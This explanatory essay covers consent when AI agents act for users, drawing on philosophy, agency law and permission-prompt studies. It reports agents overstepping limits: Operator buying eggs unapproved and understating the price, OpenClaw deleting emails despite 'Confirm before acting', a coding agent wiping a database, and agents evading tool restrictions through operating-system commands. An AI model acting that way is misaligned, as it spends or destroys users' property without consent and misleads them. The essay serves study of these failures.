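# Consent given in advance and consent inferred afterwards when AI agents act for people

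## What consent is and what changes when an AI agent acts for someone

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as buying, sending or deleting, with limited step-by-step direction. The user is the person it acts for. Many of these actions need the user's consent because they spend the user's money or commit the user to something. A user can consent beforehand, by approving a single purchase or setting a rule for a class of purchases. Otherwise the agent acts first, and someone has to work out afterwards whether the user consented, based on what the user did, said or didn't object to. Philosophers have mostly studied consent in medicine, sex and politics, while lawyers have agency law, a separate body of rules for people who act on behalf of others. Neither group had this kind of software in mind, and some of their conclusions apply to it better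 than others.

A small purchase in February 2025 shows how the question of consent arises. In *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes testing Operator, an OpenAI agent that worked a web browser for its user. He asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, and gave it his address and his logins for grocery delivery services. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, and Fowler told it that it could add more eggs there to check the final price. It switched to Instacart instead, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a $31.43 purchase, which included eggs at $13.19, a tip, a delivery fee and other fees. The AI Incident Database dates the purchase to 7 February.

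OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), published about two weeks before Operator bought the eggs, describes a policy that the agent must ask for explicit confirmation before risky steps such as completing a purchase. On a test set of 607 tasks, it asked, on average, in 92% of the cases that called for it. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. OpenAI later replaced the model behind Operator with one that had extra training on when to ask.

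Fowler's logins gave Operator access to the cards he had saved with the grocery services, which he hadn't considered when he shared the logins. Operator could therefore buy eggs, but Fowler had not given it permission to, so the question of consent is easy to answer in this case. It is harder when the user has said or done something that might count as consent.

### One ticket, six histories

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to book a flight under $400, and the agent buys a non-refundable ticket for $430. Here are six ways this could have happened.

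1. **The approved ticket.** Before paying, the agent showed the user this ticket, with its price and conditions, and the user approved it.
2. **The standing rule.** The user had earlier set a rule that the agent may spend up to $450 on a flight. This is standing authorisation: consent in advance to a class of future acts.
3. **The past overruns.** There was no such rule, but the user had accepted earlier purchases that ran over the limit, and the agent relied on that. It acted on predicted approval, an estimate that the user would say yes.
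4. **The "fine".** The user had approved nothing beyond the original request, then saw the receipt and replied "fine".
5. **The silence.** The user saw the receipt and said nothing.
6. **The unread receipt.** The agent sent a receipt and the user never looked at it.

The ticket departs from the request because it costs $30 too much and is nonrefundable, a condition the request never mentioned. Someone who wouldn't mind the extra $30 might still care a good deal about being unable to get a refund.

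### What consent is

Consent, in the sense that matters most here, is the waiver of a right. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, gives the example of someone who asks to borrow a car to reach the airport. The borrower has an obligation not to take the car, and the owner's yes removes it. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, writes that permissive consent "releases people from duties". *Flawed Consent* quotes the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd, who says that consent turns "a theft into a gift, and a trespass into a dinner party". The same physical act can therefore wrong the owner or not, depending on whether the owner consented.

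A person consents to an act as they understand it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes one party as consenting to what another does "under a certain description". The user described a flight under $400. The ticket does not fit that description, so any permission the agent had to buy it must come from another source.

Saying yes is also not enough for valid consent. A. John Simmons, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), lists five kinds of condition. The person must know the crucial facts (or be at fault for not knowing them), intend to consent, be competent to consent, and consent voluntarily, and the content must be something a person can validly agree to. Fowler typed in his logins so that Operator could search, so doing so doesn't meet the intention condition for consent to a purchase.

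Philosophers disagree about whether a person has to communicate consent in order to give it. On what Renzo calls the mental state view, a person consents by forming a certain attitude, such as waiving the claim in their own mind, and telling the other party only reports that consent. On the behavioural view, nobody has consented until they communicate it, or at least try to. If the user had privately decided that $430 would be all right and told no one, the agent would have had permission on the mental state view, with no way of knowing it, but not on the behavioural view. Renzo takes a position between the two. He argues that consent can be real but defective when the party acting on it is not sensitive to it, and that the person who consented is then still owed something, perhaps an apology, compensation or just an explanation. The dispute may matter less for purchases by software than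 elsewhere, since an agent has access only to what the user typed, clicked or left alone. On all of these views, guessing that the user has an attitude does not create it.

### Three things consent may do

People often speak as if consent had one effect. It has at least three, and they can come apart.

It can make an act **permissible**. Healey (2018), in *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action*, argues that this effect is narrower than it sounds. Consent cancels a duty owed to the person who gives it, so that the act no longer wrongs that person in that respect. The act can still be wrong for other reasons: the owner of a great painting may let someone burn it, and burning it may still be wrong. It can even wrong the person who consented. Healey's example is a patient who agrees to either of two operations. A surgeon who then picks the one she believes to be worse for the patient has permission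 to operate and has still failed in her duty of care. An agent with a $450 limit that buys the $430 ticket when the same seat was on sale for $380 looks rather similar. (Software is a poor candidate for owing duties to anyone. It seems more natural to say that the user has a claim against the company that runs the agent.)

Consent can also **bind** the user to the result. Healey distinguishes this from permissive consent because a person who agrees to a contract takes on duties, whereas the car's owner only waives one. In the flight example, the user owes $430 and has to accept the fare conditions. Permitting an act often binds the user to its result, but a purchase can also bind a user who never permitted it. Thubron, in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors*, reports that the retailer's terms treat anything bought by an agent the customer has authorised as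 "transactions authorized by you", including wrong items. According to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, US rules on electronic transfers from consumer accounts similarly presume that a transfer is authorised once the consumer has handed over credentials for an agent to pay with, even if the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. In these texts, "authorised" means that the customer has to pay, whether or not they agreed to that purchase.

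The remaining effect is to move responsibility from one person to another. *Consent and its Consequences* (1993), a University of Colorado dissertation, argues that this is the whole point of consent. The act can be attributed to both parties, and the one who consented shares moral responsibility for it. Sharing responsibility is much weaker than taking it over, and the law makes it hard to establish the stronger claim that consent relieves the other party of all responsibility. CLIC's *Voluntary assumption of risk (volenti non fit injuria)*, a guide from Hong Kong, explains that a defendant in a negligence case who relies on consent must show that the injured person agreed to absolve them of legal responsibility, did so voluntarily, and fully knew the nature and extent of the risk. Knowing that there was some risk is not enough. So a user who approves the $430 ticket has little ground to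 complain about the price, but that approval does not excuse the provider for a fault that hid the $380 seat.

Rough answers for the six versions look like this.

| Version | Was the purchase permissible when the agent made it? | Does it bind the user? | Does responsibility move to the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved ticket | Yes | Yes | A large share, for what the agent disclosed |
| Standing rule | Yes, if the $450 rule survives the later request for under $400 and covers non-refundable fares | Probably | Some, for setting the rule; less for the choice of this ticket |
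| Past overruns | Doubtful | Possibly, depending on what the user's conduct led others to believe | A little, if the user knew the agent would rely on past purchases |
| "Fine" | No, unless later consent can reach back in time | Probably, since the law lets a person adopt an unauthorised act (ratification) | Some, for keeping the ticket; the decision to buy was not the user's |
| Silence | No, with the same proviso if the silence expressed consent | Depends on whether silence meant acceptance in that setting | Perhaps for losses the user could have prevented by speaking up |
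| Unread receipt | No | Only through something earlier, such as terms the user accepted at sign-up | Little, unless the user had undertaken to check |

The three effects differ most in the case of the unread receipt. Under some terms of service, a user could owe the full $430 for a purchase that they never permitted and did nothing to bring about beyond asking for a cheaper one. The user's "fine" may well settle who pays, but they had not yet said it when the agent paid the airline.

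### Why the purchase cannot show that the user agreed

In all six versions, the airline holds the same booking and the card statement shows the same charge. Because the purchase is identical in each version, it can't be a reason to believe that the user consented. Any such reason has to be something the user did, said, or knew about and chose to leave alone. Simmons gives a similar account of actual consent, in which even tacit consent, the kind people give by silence or inaction, consists in their own acts or omissions when they face a clear choice.

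Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, explain that under agency law, an agent's actual authority depends on what the principal (the person the agent represents) indicates the agent should do. Apparent authority, which a third party such as a seller may rely on, also depends on indications from the principal, such as a job title. An agent cannot create or expand either kind of authority by acting as if it had it.

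An agent's record of asking first does little to show that the user approved a disputed purchase. If the agent nearly always asks, most of its purchases did have approval. But users mostly dispute purchases they do not remember approving, and the occasions when the agent failed to ask will be heavily over-represented among those. The agent that bought Fowler's eggs, for example, asked 92% of the time in tests. If the user did approve the $430 ticket, the better evidence would be the actual approval.

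This mistake is easiest to make with past overruns. Suppose an agent overspent on three earlier trips and the user never opened the receipts. If the agent relies on those trips to justify a fourth overspend, it is relying entirely on its own conduct. If the user had read the receipts, noticed the overspending and kept using the agent as before, the user's conduct would give some basis for inferring consent, though how much it would cover is a separate question. An agent's account of what it did can't provide that basis either. Operator told Fowler about the egg purchase afterwards, but gave the total as $19.68, which was $11.75 too low.

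### What AI agents add

A human travel agent could produce all six versions too, but software makes them harder to sort out. An AI agent chooses its own steps, so a user often consents to an aim and learns the means later. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* recounts how a startup founder, Sebastian Heyneman, told an agent to secure him a speaking opportunity at Davos, and it got him a slot for $30,000, which he could not afford. Drawing on a workshop of thirty experts, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) note in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* that one instruction can set off a long chain of dependent sub-actions, which get harder to attribute at each step, and that the model, the tools and the data may all belong to different parties. They add that an agent may act faster than a person could review. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production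 Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which the agent had misinterpreted a routine task. A user's failure to object during those nine seconds is not evidence of consent.

In an example from Riedl and Desai, a human agent who spends $150 against a $100 limit has to pay the $50 difference if the overspending was beyond the agent's authority. By the same rule, a human travel agent who bought the $430 ticket without authority would owe the user $30. This liability gives human agents a reason to check first. Software has no money and faces no penalties, so the $30 has to come from the user, the airline, the company that provides the agent, or perhaps a card issuer.

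## What consent given in advance permits, and where it stops

In the versions with the approved ticket and the standing rule, the user waived their claim against the purchase before the agent paid. How much they gave up depends on the consent's scope, the set of acts it covers. Approving one ticket covers only that purchase, but a user who allows up to $450 for any flight consents to tickets they have never seen, including some that may not yet be on sale.

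Either kind of consent can fail if the user was ill-informed, unfit to decide or under pressure. With flights, the usual problem is too little information. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, holds that uninformed consent misfires, meaning it never produces a permission, and that people need to know more when the stakes are higher. She compares buying a sweater from a shop with a generous return policy to buying one where all sales are final. When the sale is final, a careful buyer checks the fit and reads the care instructions. The $430 ticket is also a final sale, so a screen showing only the price and departure time may not give the user enough information, even if that would be enough for a refundable one.

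### Words, clicks and states of mind

Suppose the user means to scroll past the ticket and taps "approve" by accident. If consent is a state of mind, as the legal philosophers Heidi Hurd and Larry Alexander believe, the user has not consented. The purchase then wrongs them, even though the agent had good evidence of consent and perhaps nobody is to blame. Bolinger (2019) points out in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent* that most views on which consent must be communicated agree, because they require the user to intend to communicate it. An agent can't tell an accidental tap from a deliberate one, so on any of these views it can never be sure that it has permission.

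Bolinger thinks this defeats much of the purpose of consent. In her example, Arnold asks Beth to perform surgery that he wants but doesn't strictly need. If Beth's permission depends on an intention she can't observe, nothing Arnold signs or says removes the risk that she is seriously wronging him. If Beth is conscientious, she might refuse, and Arnold would lose an operation he wanted.

She proposes that communicating consent, even by accident, is enough to give permission unless the person cancels it or the other party has evidence that they didn't mean it. She also requires that it be public knowledge in the community that the behaviour signals consent, and that people be able to avoid the behaviour without undue burden. Telling a flatmate to feel free to borrow the car meets both requirements, so the owner can't complain afterwards that they said it without thinking. By the same reasoning,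 an accidental tap on a button marked "buy this ticket for $430" permits the purchase.

Bolinger also limits when one party may rely on a weak signal of consent. If a mistake would be harmful, mostly to the person whose consent is in question, and a much clearer signal is easy to get, the other party has to get it. An agent about to spend $430 that the airline won't refund can ask the person first.

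She treats errors differently when the person did nothing to cause them. Because of a mix-up, a nurse hands a doctor a consent form that appears to carry the patient's signature, though the patient never signed. The doctor is blameless, but the surgery still wrongs the patient, who should get compensation. An agent that buys a ticket because another program wrongly reported the user's approval is in much the same position as the doctor, since the user did nothing to cause the report, however convincing it was.

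Bolinger's account seems the most workable of these for software, because it ties permission to things an agent can detect. Its weakness is that the conventions for using AI agents are so new. Bolinger imagines a newcomer, Adele, who wanders into a silent auction and raises her hand without knowing that this counts as a bid. In Bolinger's view, Adele has consented unless the auctioneer can tell that she doesn't understand. This is fair enough when nearly everyone else in the room knows the rules. But most users of AI agents are still in Adele's position, and a company can hardly assume that everyone knows the meaning of a gesture it has only just invented.

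### "Book whatever is sensible"

Now suppose the user set no price limit and said "book whatever is sensible". That instruction gives the agent a goal but doesn't specify how to reach it. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of methods for keeping agents within their permissions, Zhou and Zhang (2026) note that permission to reach a goal one way need not cover another. In their example, an assistant writing a report from a set of records can process them locally or send them to an outside service, but only the second option shows the records to another company. Similarly, a booking agent might buy a seat from the airline or from a reseller that asks for the user's passport number.

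Bolinger cites Hallie Liberto, who argues against Tom Dougherty that people can consent to something without intending every significant aspect of it. Some version of Liberto's view must be right, because otherwise nobody could authorize a travel agent to choose the details of a trip. But a person giving a general permission should at least know what kind of decision they are handing over and how badly it could turn out. A frequent flyer booking a short trip knows roughly what fares cost and stands to lose a few hundred dollars, so "whatever is sensible" plausibly covers the $430 price. Sebastian Heyneman, whose agent got him a $30,000 slot at Davos, had much less idea of what his request could cost.

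The refund condition is different, because a non-refundable fare is sensible for a traveller whose plans are fixed but foolish for one still waiting for a visa, and the agent may not know which is the case. Unless it has good reason to think the trip is certain, the instruction doesn't give it enough information to choose, so it should ask. If the user had also said "under $400", the word "sensible" would only guide the choice among tickets below that price.

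*Delegation Rights* (2026), which covers agents that use people's online accounts, sets a stricter standard. Authorisation counts as explicit only if the user knows which data the agent can see, how long its access lasts, which actions it may take and which need separate confirmation. "Book whatever is sensible" mentions none of these. Nearly every casual instruction would fail in the same way, so the standard is better suited to the moment when a user connects an account than to each later request.

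Precise rules can also fail to capture what a person wants. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) want the responsible person to write their judgement into rules beforehand. They compare this to an investor who sets the prices at which to buy and sell shares, so that any trade within those settings can fairly be attributed to the investor. They concede that whoever drafts the rules may leave out something that turns out to matter, and cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that a system pursuing an incomplete objective will often push whatever the objective omits to an extreme. Told only to stay under $400, an agent might book a $310 flight that requires the user to sleep in airports for two nights. The ticket fits the rule, but most users would be surprised to hear that they had agreed to it.

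A user can reduce both problems by combining firm limits with questions from the agent. Some of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey let people choose which future acts to allow, which to refuse and which to be asked about. For example, the user could allow any refundable fare under $400 and have the agent ask about any other fare.

### Why a person can take consent back

A standing rule may be months old by the time an agent acts on it, and the user may have changed their mind. Most people assume they can withdraw consent. *Fickle consent* (Dougherty, 2013) asks why they can, when they can't withdraw a promise in the same way. In one example, Alfred has arranged for Dougherty to pierce his ear, but loses his nerve on the day. In another, Bethany has said that Dougherty may cut across her lawn, but takes it back because she wrongly blames him for her missing garden gnome. Dougherty knows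 that both will later say it would have been fine, but he still isn't permitted to go ahead. If Alfred had instead promised to help someone move house, he couldn't release himself by changing his mind.

Dougherty argues that autonomy doesn't explain why Alfred can withdraw his consent, because his earlier decision was as much his own as the later one. Reading his consent as conditional on his not changing his mind doesn't explain it either, since he could have withdrawn even unconditional consent. And if the present had a special status that cancelled past decisions, it would cancel promises too.

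Dougherty's own explanation is that people are better off under a general rule that lets present dissent defeat past consent. One reason is flexibility. If Antonio, deeply in love, tells his boyfriend that he may enter Antonio's home whenever he likes, and the two soon become bitter enemies, the rule lets Antonio keep him out. Dougherty doesn't think flexibility settles the matter, because under the opposite rule a cautious person could keep it by giving only conditional consent, and under the actual rule people can give it up by making promises. He puts more weight on evidence. It is usually easy to find out whether someone consents now by asking them, but finding out what they consented to earlier depends on memory and on words that may have been unclear at the time.

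The argument from evidence is weaker for software, since an agent's log may hold every word the user typed. But a log of "book it on Friday" doesn't show whether the user meant "book it on Friday unless I say otherwise", and the agent can usually still ask. The argument from flexibility is, if anything, stronger, because users can easily forget a standing rule.

Dougherty makes an exception for binding contracts and requires the dissent to be "well-formed", which roughly means the person is in a fit state of mind. He leaves the term vague on purpose. In a case invented by the philosopher Andy Egan, the Sirens change what Odysseus wants without driving him mad, and he calmly asks his crew to untie him. Dougherty thinks they must, but a conference audience voted 27 to 10, by show of hands, that the crew could leave him tied up. Dougherty does think a surgeon might plausibly ignore a patient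 who consented to an operation without anaesthetic and then, in pain and panic, asks the surgeon to stop.

Sun disagrees about the surgeon. Her main example is a real case from a video that went viral in 2013. A woman called Jessica had told her boyfriend, Clayton, to push her off a cliff on a rope swing if she couldn't make herself jump. At the edge she repeatedly told him not to, but he pushed her. She was glad afterwards, but Sun argues that he still wronged her.

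Sun gives two arguments that consent of this kind can't be irrevocable. First, Jessica could have watched dozens of videos beforehand and still not have known how she would feel at the edge, so she was not informed enough to give up the right to change her mind, and her consent was valid only until she withdrew it. Second, Sun thinks the power to consent exists partly to protect a person's experience of their own body, and that nobody has the authority to take that protection away from their future self. A frightened person's refusal therefore counts even if fear has clouded their judgement.

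Sun limits her conclusion to bodies and accepts that consent over property can be irrevocable, as it is with a gift. A user who wants to call off a purchase therefore has a stronger case under Dougherty's rule, which covers property as well as bodies. Sun's argument from information can't be extended to purchases without invalidating every non-refundable ticket, since a traveller can't know when booking how they will feel about the trip a month later. She also argues that the standard for withdrawing consent should be lower than the standard for giving it, because someone who holds back from acting on another person's consent seldom wrongs them. That argument does apply to purchases, so if a user types "stop" in a temper, the agent should stop without first assessing whether they are calm enough to mean it.

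### Changing one's mind while the agent is working

Suppose the agent is comparing air fares when the user decides to take the train instead. If the user doesn't say so, the agent loses its permission immediately on the state-of-mind view, even though it has no way of finding out. On a communication view, the permission lasts until the user says something. Once the user types "stop", the agent may not buy the ticket on any of the views. If it has already paid, the change of mind is too late to make the purchase impermissible. The user then has a contract with the airline, and Dougherty thinks contracts should hold when the other party relies heavily on them and the person who changed their mind has relatively little to lose.

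Suppose a user presses stop and the agent makes a purchase two seconds later, before it has processed the message. Philosophers who treat consent as communication disagree about whether the other party has to take in the message, and the same question arises when consent is withdrawn. If sending the message is enough to withdraw consent, the purchase was impermissible. The company that runs the agent might still be excused under Sun's distinction between acting impermissibly and deserving blame, though less easily if it could have made the button work faster.

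Stopping can also harm the user. An agent told to change a flight booking may have cancelled the old ticket but not yet bought the new one when the user says "stop", and a literal stop would leave the user with no flight. There is less reason to obey "stop" to the letter in such a case. It would be better for the agent to make no further commitments, tell the user what has been done so far and ask how to proceed.

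A user who always loses their nerve about travelling might instead tell the agent to ignore any later cancellation. Under Dougherty's rule, that instruction wouldn't hold if they calmly changed their mind. He suggests other ways for people to bind themselves, such as promising someone else to pay a penalty if they back out. A non-refundable ticket already does this fairly well, since the user can still stay at home but loses $430 if they do.

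### When the work has passed to others

Telling an agent to stop doesn't always stop the task. The agent may have handed the search to a second agent, which has placed an order with a reseller. Jenkins and colleagues warn that when a user withdraws consent partway through, the withdrawal may not reach everyone involved, and another agent may carry on. Zhou and Zhang add that a queued message can go out after the user has withdrawn approval for it, and that a program which never received a confirmation may repeat something it had already done, which with flights could mean buying a second ticket.

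Some effects of an agent's actions cannot be undone. In an example from Jenkins and colleagues, an agent gives the user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a table and tries elsewhere, but the first restaurant still has the address.

According to *Delegation Rights*, withdrawing consent should cancel the agent's credentials (the digital keys that give it access), halt any pending automated steps and, where the law or a contract requires it, trigger deletion of the data. The user should be able to do this without closing their account. Blycha and colleagues would derive each sub-agent's credential from that of the agent above it, so that cancelling one cancels all those below. A company that hasn't yet heard about the cancellation could still accept the credential until it expires. If credentials last an hour, an agent might go on using one for up to an hour after the user withdraws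 consent. Blycha and colleagues also point out that a seller who had no notice of the withdrawal may still be able to hold the user to a deal.

Withdrawing consent is more complicated when an agent serves several people. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA, in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent line of authorisation remains valid. This prevents one person from ending the agent's access for everyone else. But a user who has authorised the same agent by two routes would have to revoke both.

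### Deciding about sub-agents beforehand

At common law, human agents may not pass on their authority without the principal's express or implied permission, except for purely ministerial tasks, meaning routine ones that call for no judgement. The rule protects the principal's choice to rely on a particular person's judgement. Blycha and colleagues say that the rule doesn't govern software, which is not an agent in law, but that the reason behind it may apply even more strongly to AI agents, because they can create sub-agents faster than anyone could review them.

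They propose that the agent's instructions state, before it starts, whether it may create sub-agents, how many and how many levels deep, which models and machines these may run on, how much each may spend, and when their authority expires. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) similarly includes delegation up to a fixed depth among the types it defines for agents, and treats it as crucial that an agent's scope can be narrowed when authority is passed on. Cryptography can enforce part of this. Zhou and Zhang explain that some credentials prevent the holder from passing on more permissions than it has.

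The user needs a limit on total spending as well as on each sub-agent. If an agent may create three sub-agents, each of which may create three more, down to a depth of three, there can be 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 sub-agents. If the original agent and all 39 sub-agents each have the user's $450 limit, together they can spend $18,000 without breaking a rule. Blycha and colleagues include a limit on the total in their scheme. The scheme is their own design, and they list empirical validation among its open questions. They also acknowledge that cancelling credentials doesn't affect a sub-agent created outside the rules, because it holds no derived credential. The main protection is that companies which check credentials will refuse to deal with it.

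### Other people's rights

A user can waive only their own claims, however carefully they word an authorisation. As Dougherty remarks in passing, Alfred cannot consent on behalf of Bethany. Delegating to an agent doesn't change this. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes the entitlement an agent exercises as still the user's, subject to limits that would constrain the user too. Someone who needs a co-signature to move money out of a joint account can't avoid that requirement by sending an agent. A user booking for two may spend their own money on a friend's seat, but the friend has to agree before the agent gives the friend's passport number to a reseller. One of the types in *Overlaying Governance* fits such cases because it makes a delegation valid only if several people authorise it. That type doesn't help bystanders who never dealt with the agent, and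 what they can claim if the agent harms them doesn't depend on the user's consent.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* also makes the more ambitious claim that if a user is entitled to a service, there should be a strong presumption against blocking an agent the user sends to use it. This needs a further argument, because the airline has rights over its own website, and the user can't waive those either.

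## How AI agents ask for approval, and how well people judge what they approve

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to "Confirm before acting" (Fortune, 2026). It deleted more than 200 messages anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone. In a post reproduced in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she describes running to her Mac mini to halt it. The agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Dataconomy reports that the volume of mail in her real inbox triggered a technical process that removed the instruction, but the summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026)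 says the agent ignored her commands.

On either account, Yue had not consented to the deletions. But her instruction was only text for the model to follow, and nothing else seems to have required her approval before a deletion. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, concludes from the case that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced limit.

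Other users have run into the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents that destroyed, corrupted or leaked files, or could have. In 56 of them, the model had failed to follow the user's instructions. In 38 of those, it still had the instruction and acted against it, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of the model's working text when the software condensed a long session. Some reports involved both. Most of the reports are user complaints posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so they are better evidence of how agents go wrong than of how often.

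Developers have four main ways to get a user's approval beforehand. The agent can ask about each action or present a whole plan, the user can write rules, or a second AI model can review each action in the user's place. Many products combine them.

### A prompt for each act

An approval prompt lets the user allow or refuse a particular act before it happens. The user sees a description of the act, usually with two buttons, and the program that runs the agent's commands waits for an answer. In the flight example, the prompt is the screen that shows the $430 ticket before the agent pays.

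AI agents don't always ask for approval when users expect them to. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. With its "Needs approval" setting on, Anthropic's chatbot Claude still created an email draft without asking, though a user who had chosen that setting could reasonably think Claude would do nothing without their approval. Users could prevent this only by cutting off Claude's access to the tool. In its ordinary chat mode, OpenAI's ChatGPT asked about every act that needed a permission. In agent mode, where it controlled a remote browser, it opened Gmail without asking, and the researchers found no way to set permissions for that browser.

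When a prompt does appear, it may give the user little useful information. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed. In their example, a user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word with another in a file. The prompt shows a string of chained commands that checks whether the file exists, edits it and searches the result. One of the possible answers also stops Codex from asking again about that kind of edit. Short commands can be just as unclear. Approving a routine-looking prompt to run a file named "setup.py" lets the computer do whatever is in the file. Similarly, a booking agent that asked "Submit this form?" on the airline's payment page would give its user little information about what they were approving.

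Users also stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that many click by reflex. A high approval rate doesn't prove this, since careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything was safe. To find out more, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the wording on the screen had changed. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts.

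The testers had none of their own code at stake, so they had less reason to read carefully than people at work do, but they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The drop over a session fits what security researchers call approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as the requests pile up. The exact rate of decline probably wouldn't carry over to programmers with a project to protect, because bored testers may tire faster.

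Some programmers also say they approve requests without reading them carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent to go faster.

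But about 77% of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect. 62% said they would never let an agent see sensitive data. These are volunteers describing their own behaviour, and Anthropic's testers did far worse than such answers would suggest, even with a plainly dangerous command.

### Approving a plan

An agent can also set out what it intends to do and ask the user to approve the whole plan. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of prompts to approve single actions. Users reject plans more often because a plan is written in ordinary language, it arrives once, and they can compare it with what they wanted.

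The 39% suggests that people who approve almost every command will still challenge an agent when they have a reason to. It doesn't measure how well they spot danger, because a user may reject a plan for being slow or because they have thought of something better. Anthropic reports no test in which people had to find a dangerous step hidden in a plan.

After a user approves a plan, the agent may depart from it without anyone noticing, unless the software compares each later act with the plan. The plan is only text, as Yue's instruction was. Suppose the user approves a plan to search three airlines, pick the cheapest flight under $400 and pay. If the agent finds nothing under $400, it needs a new approval to buy a $430 ticket. An agent that treats the plan as general permission to book a flight will buy the ticket without asking.

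More stopping points would help. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only the final one, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. But each stopping point adds a prompt, and too many would have the user clicking every ten seconds again.

### Rules the user writes

Standing rules usually offer three choices for a class of acts: always allow, always ask, or never. The user sets the rule on a settings page and may see nothing afterwards if the choice is "always allow" or "never". The software checks each act against the rule before carrying it out, so the rule, unlike Yue's instruction, stays in force even if the model loses track of it.

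These checks often depend on how a command is worded rather than what it does. For instance, blocking the usual command for deleting a file leaves many others that do the same thing. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, agents got past a restriction on their built-in tools by running an operating system command instead. Users also loosen rules to get a job done. One person switched off delete protection so that an agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

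Many rules are very broad from the start. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some kind of command without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any command, and another 43% whose rules are nearly as broad because they let the agent run any program in a language such as Python. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. These users consented in advance to a class of acts, but it is doubtful how many had thought about what that class contained.

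Yan tested whether rules about consequences would serve ordinary people better. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. It attempted 18 actions; 11 were part of its assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the person's private messages. One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, an AI model had decided beforehand which actions to allow and which to refer to the participant. Before the day began, a third group wrote four rules about spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

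| Arrangement | Participants | Excess acts blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent on permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for every act | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| AI review, with prompts for doubtful acts | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

The people who wrote their own rules had the least protection. After statistical adjustment, their rate of blocking excess acts was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who answered every prompt (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than that of the group with AI review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time.

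Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so most rules left the decision until the assistant asked. Every attempt to access private information in the simulation went beyond the task, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without interfering with the task. Participants didn't know what the assistant would try, and only 10 of the 35 chose "never" for private information, while 23 chose "ask".

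When the assistant did ask about an excess act, people who had written rules approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that answered every prompt. Selection may explain some of that gap, since anyone who chose "never" saw no prompts to refuse. But acts stopped by a "never" rule count as blocked, so selection doesn't explain why the rule-writers blocked fewer acts overall. Perhaps people who had just written rules felt they had already done their checking, though the experiment can't establish whether that was the reason.

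Users don't always object to acts that go beyond the task. Someone who sees an offer of $12 travel insurance and accepts it has agreed to buy insurance, even if they never asked for it. Another of Yan's results is harder to explain this way. Before the simulation, participants said how they wanted an assistant to treat various acts. People in the rules group later received 56 prompts about excess acts that they had said it should never do, and they approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds, or they may have found it easier to refuse in general than when the assistant was waiting for an answer.

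The experiment used pretend money and one scripted day, and its four categories were coarse. Yan also assigned some later recruits to the rules group without randomising, though the result was similar among earlier recruits. Participants reported feeling in control under all three arrangements, so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to how well a permission system protects them.

### A model that decides in the user's place

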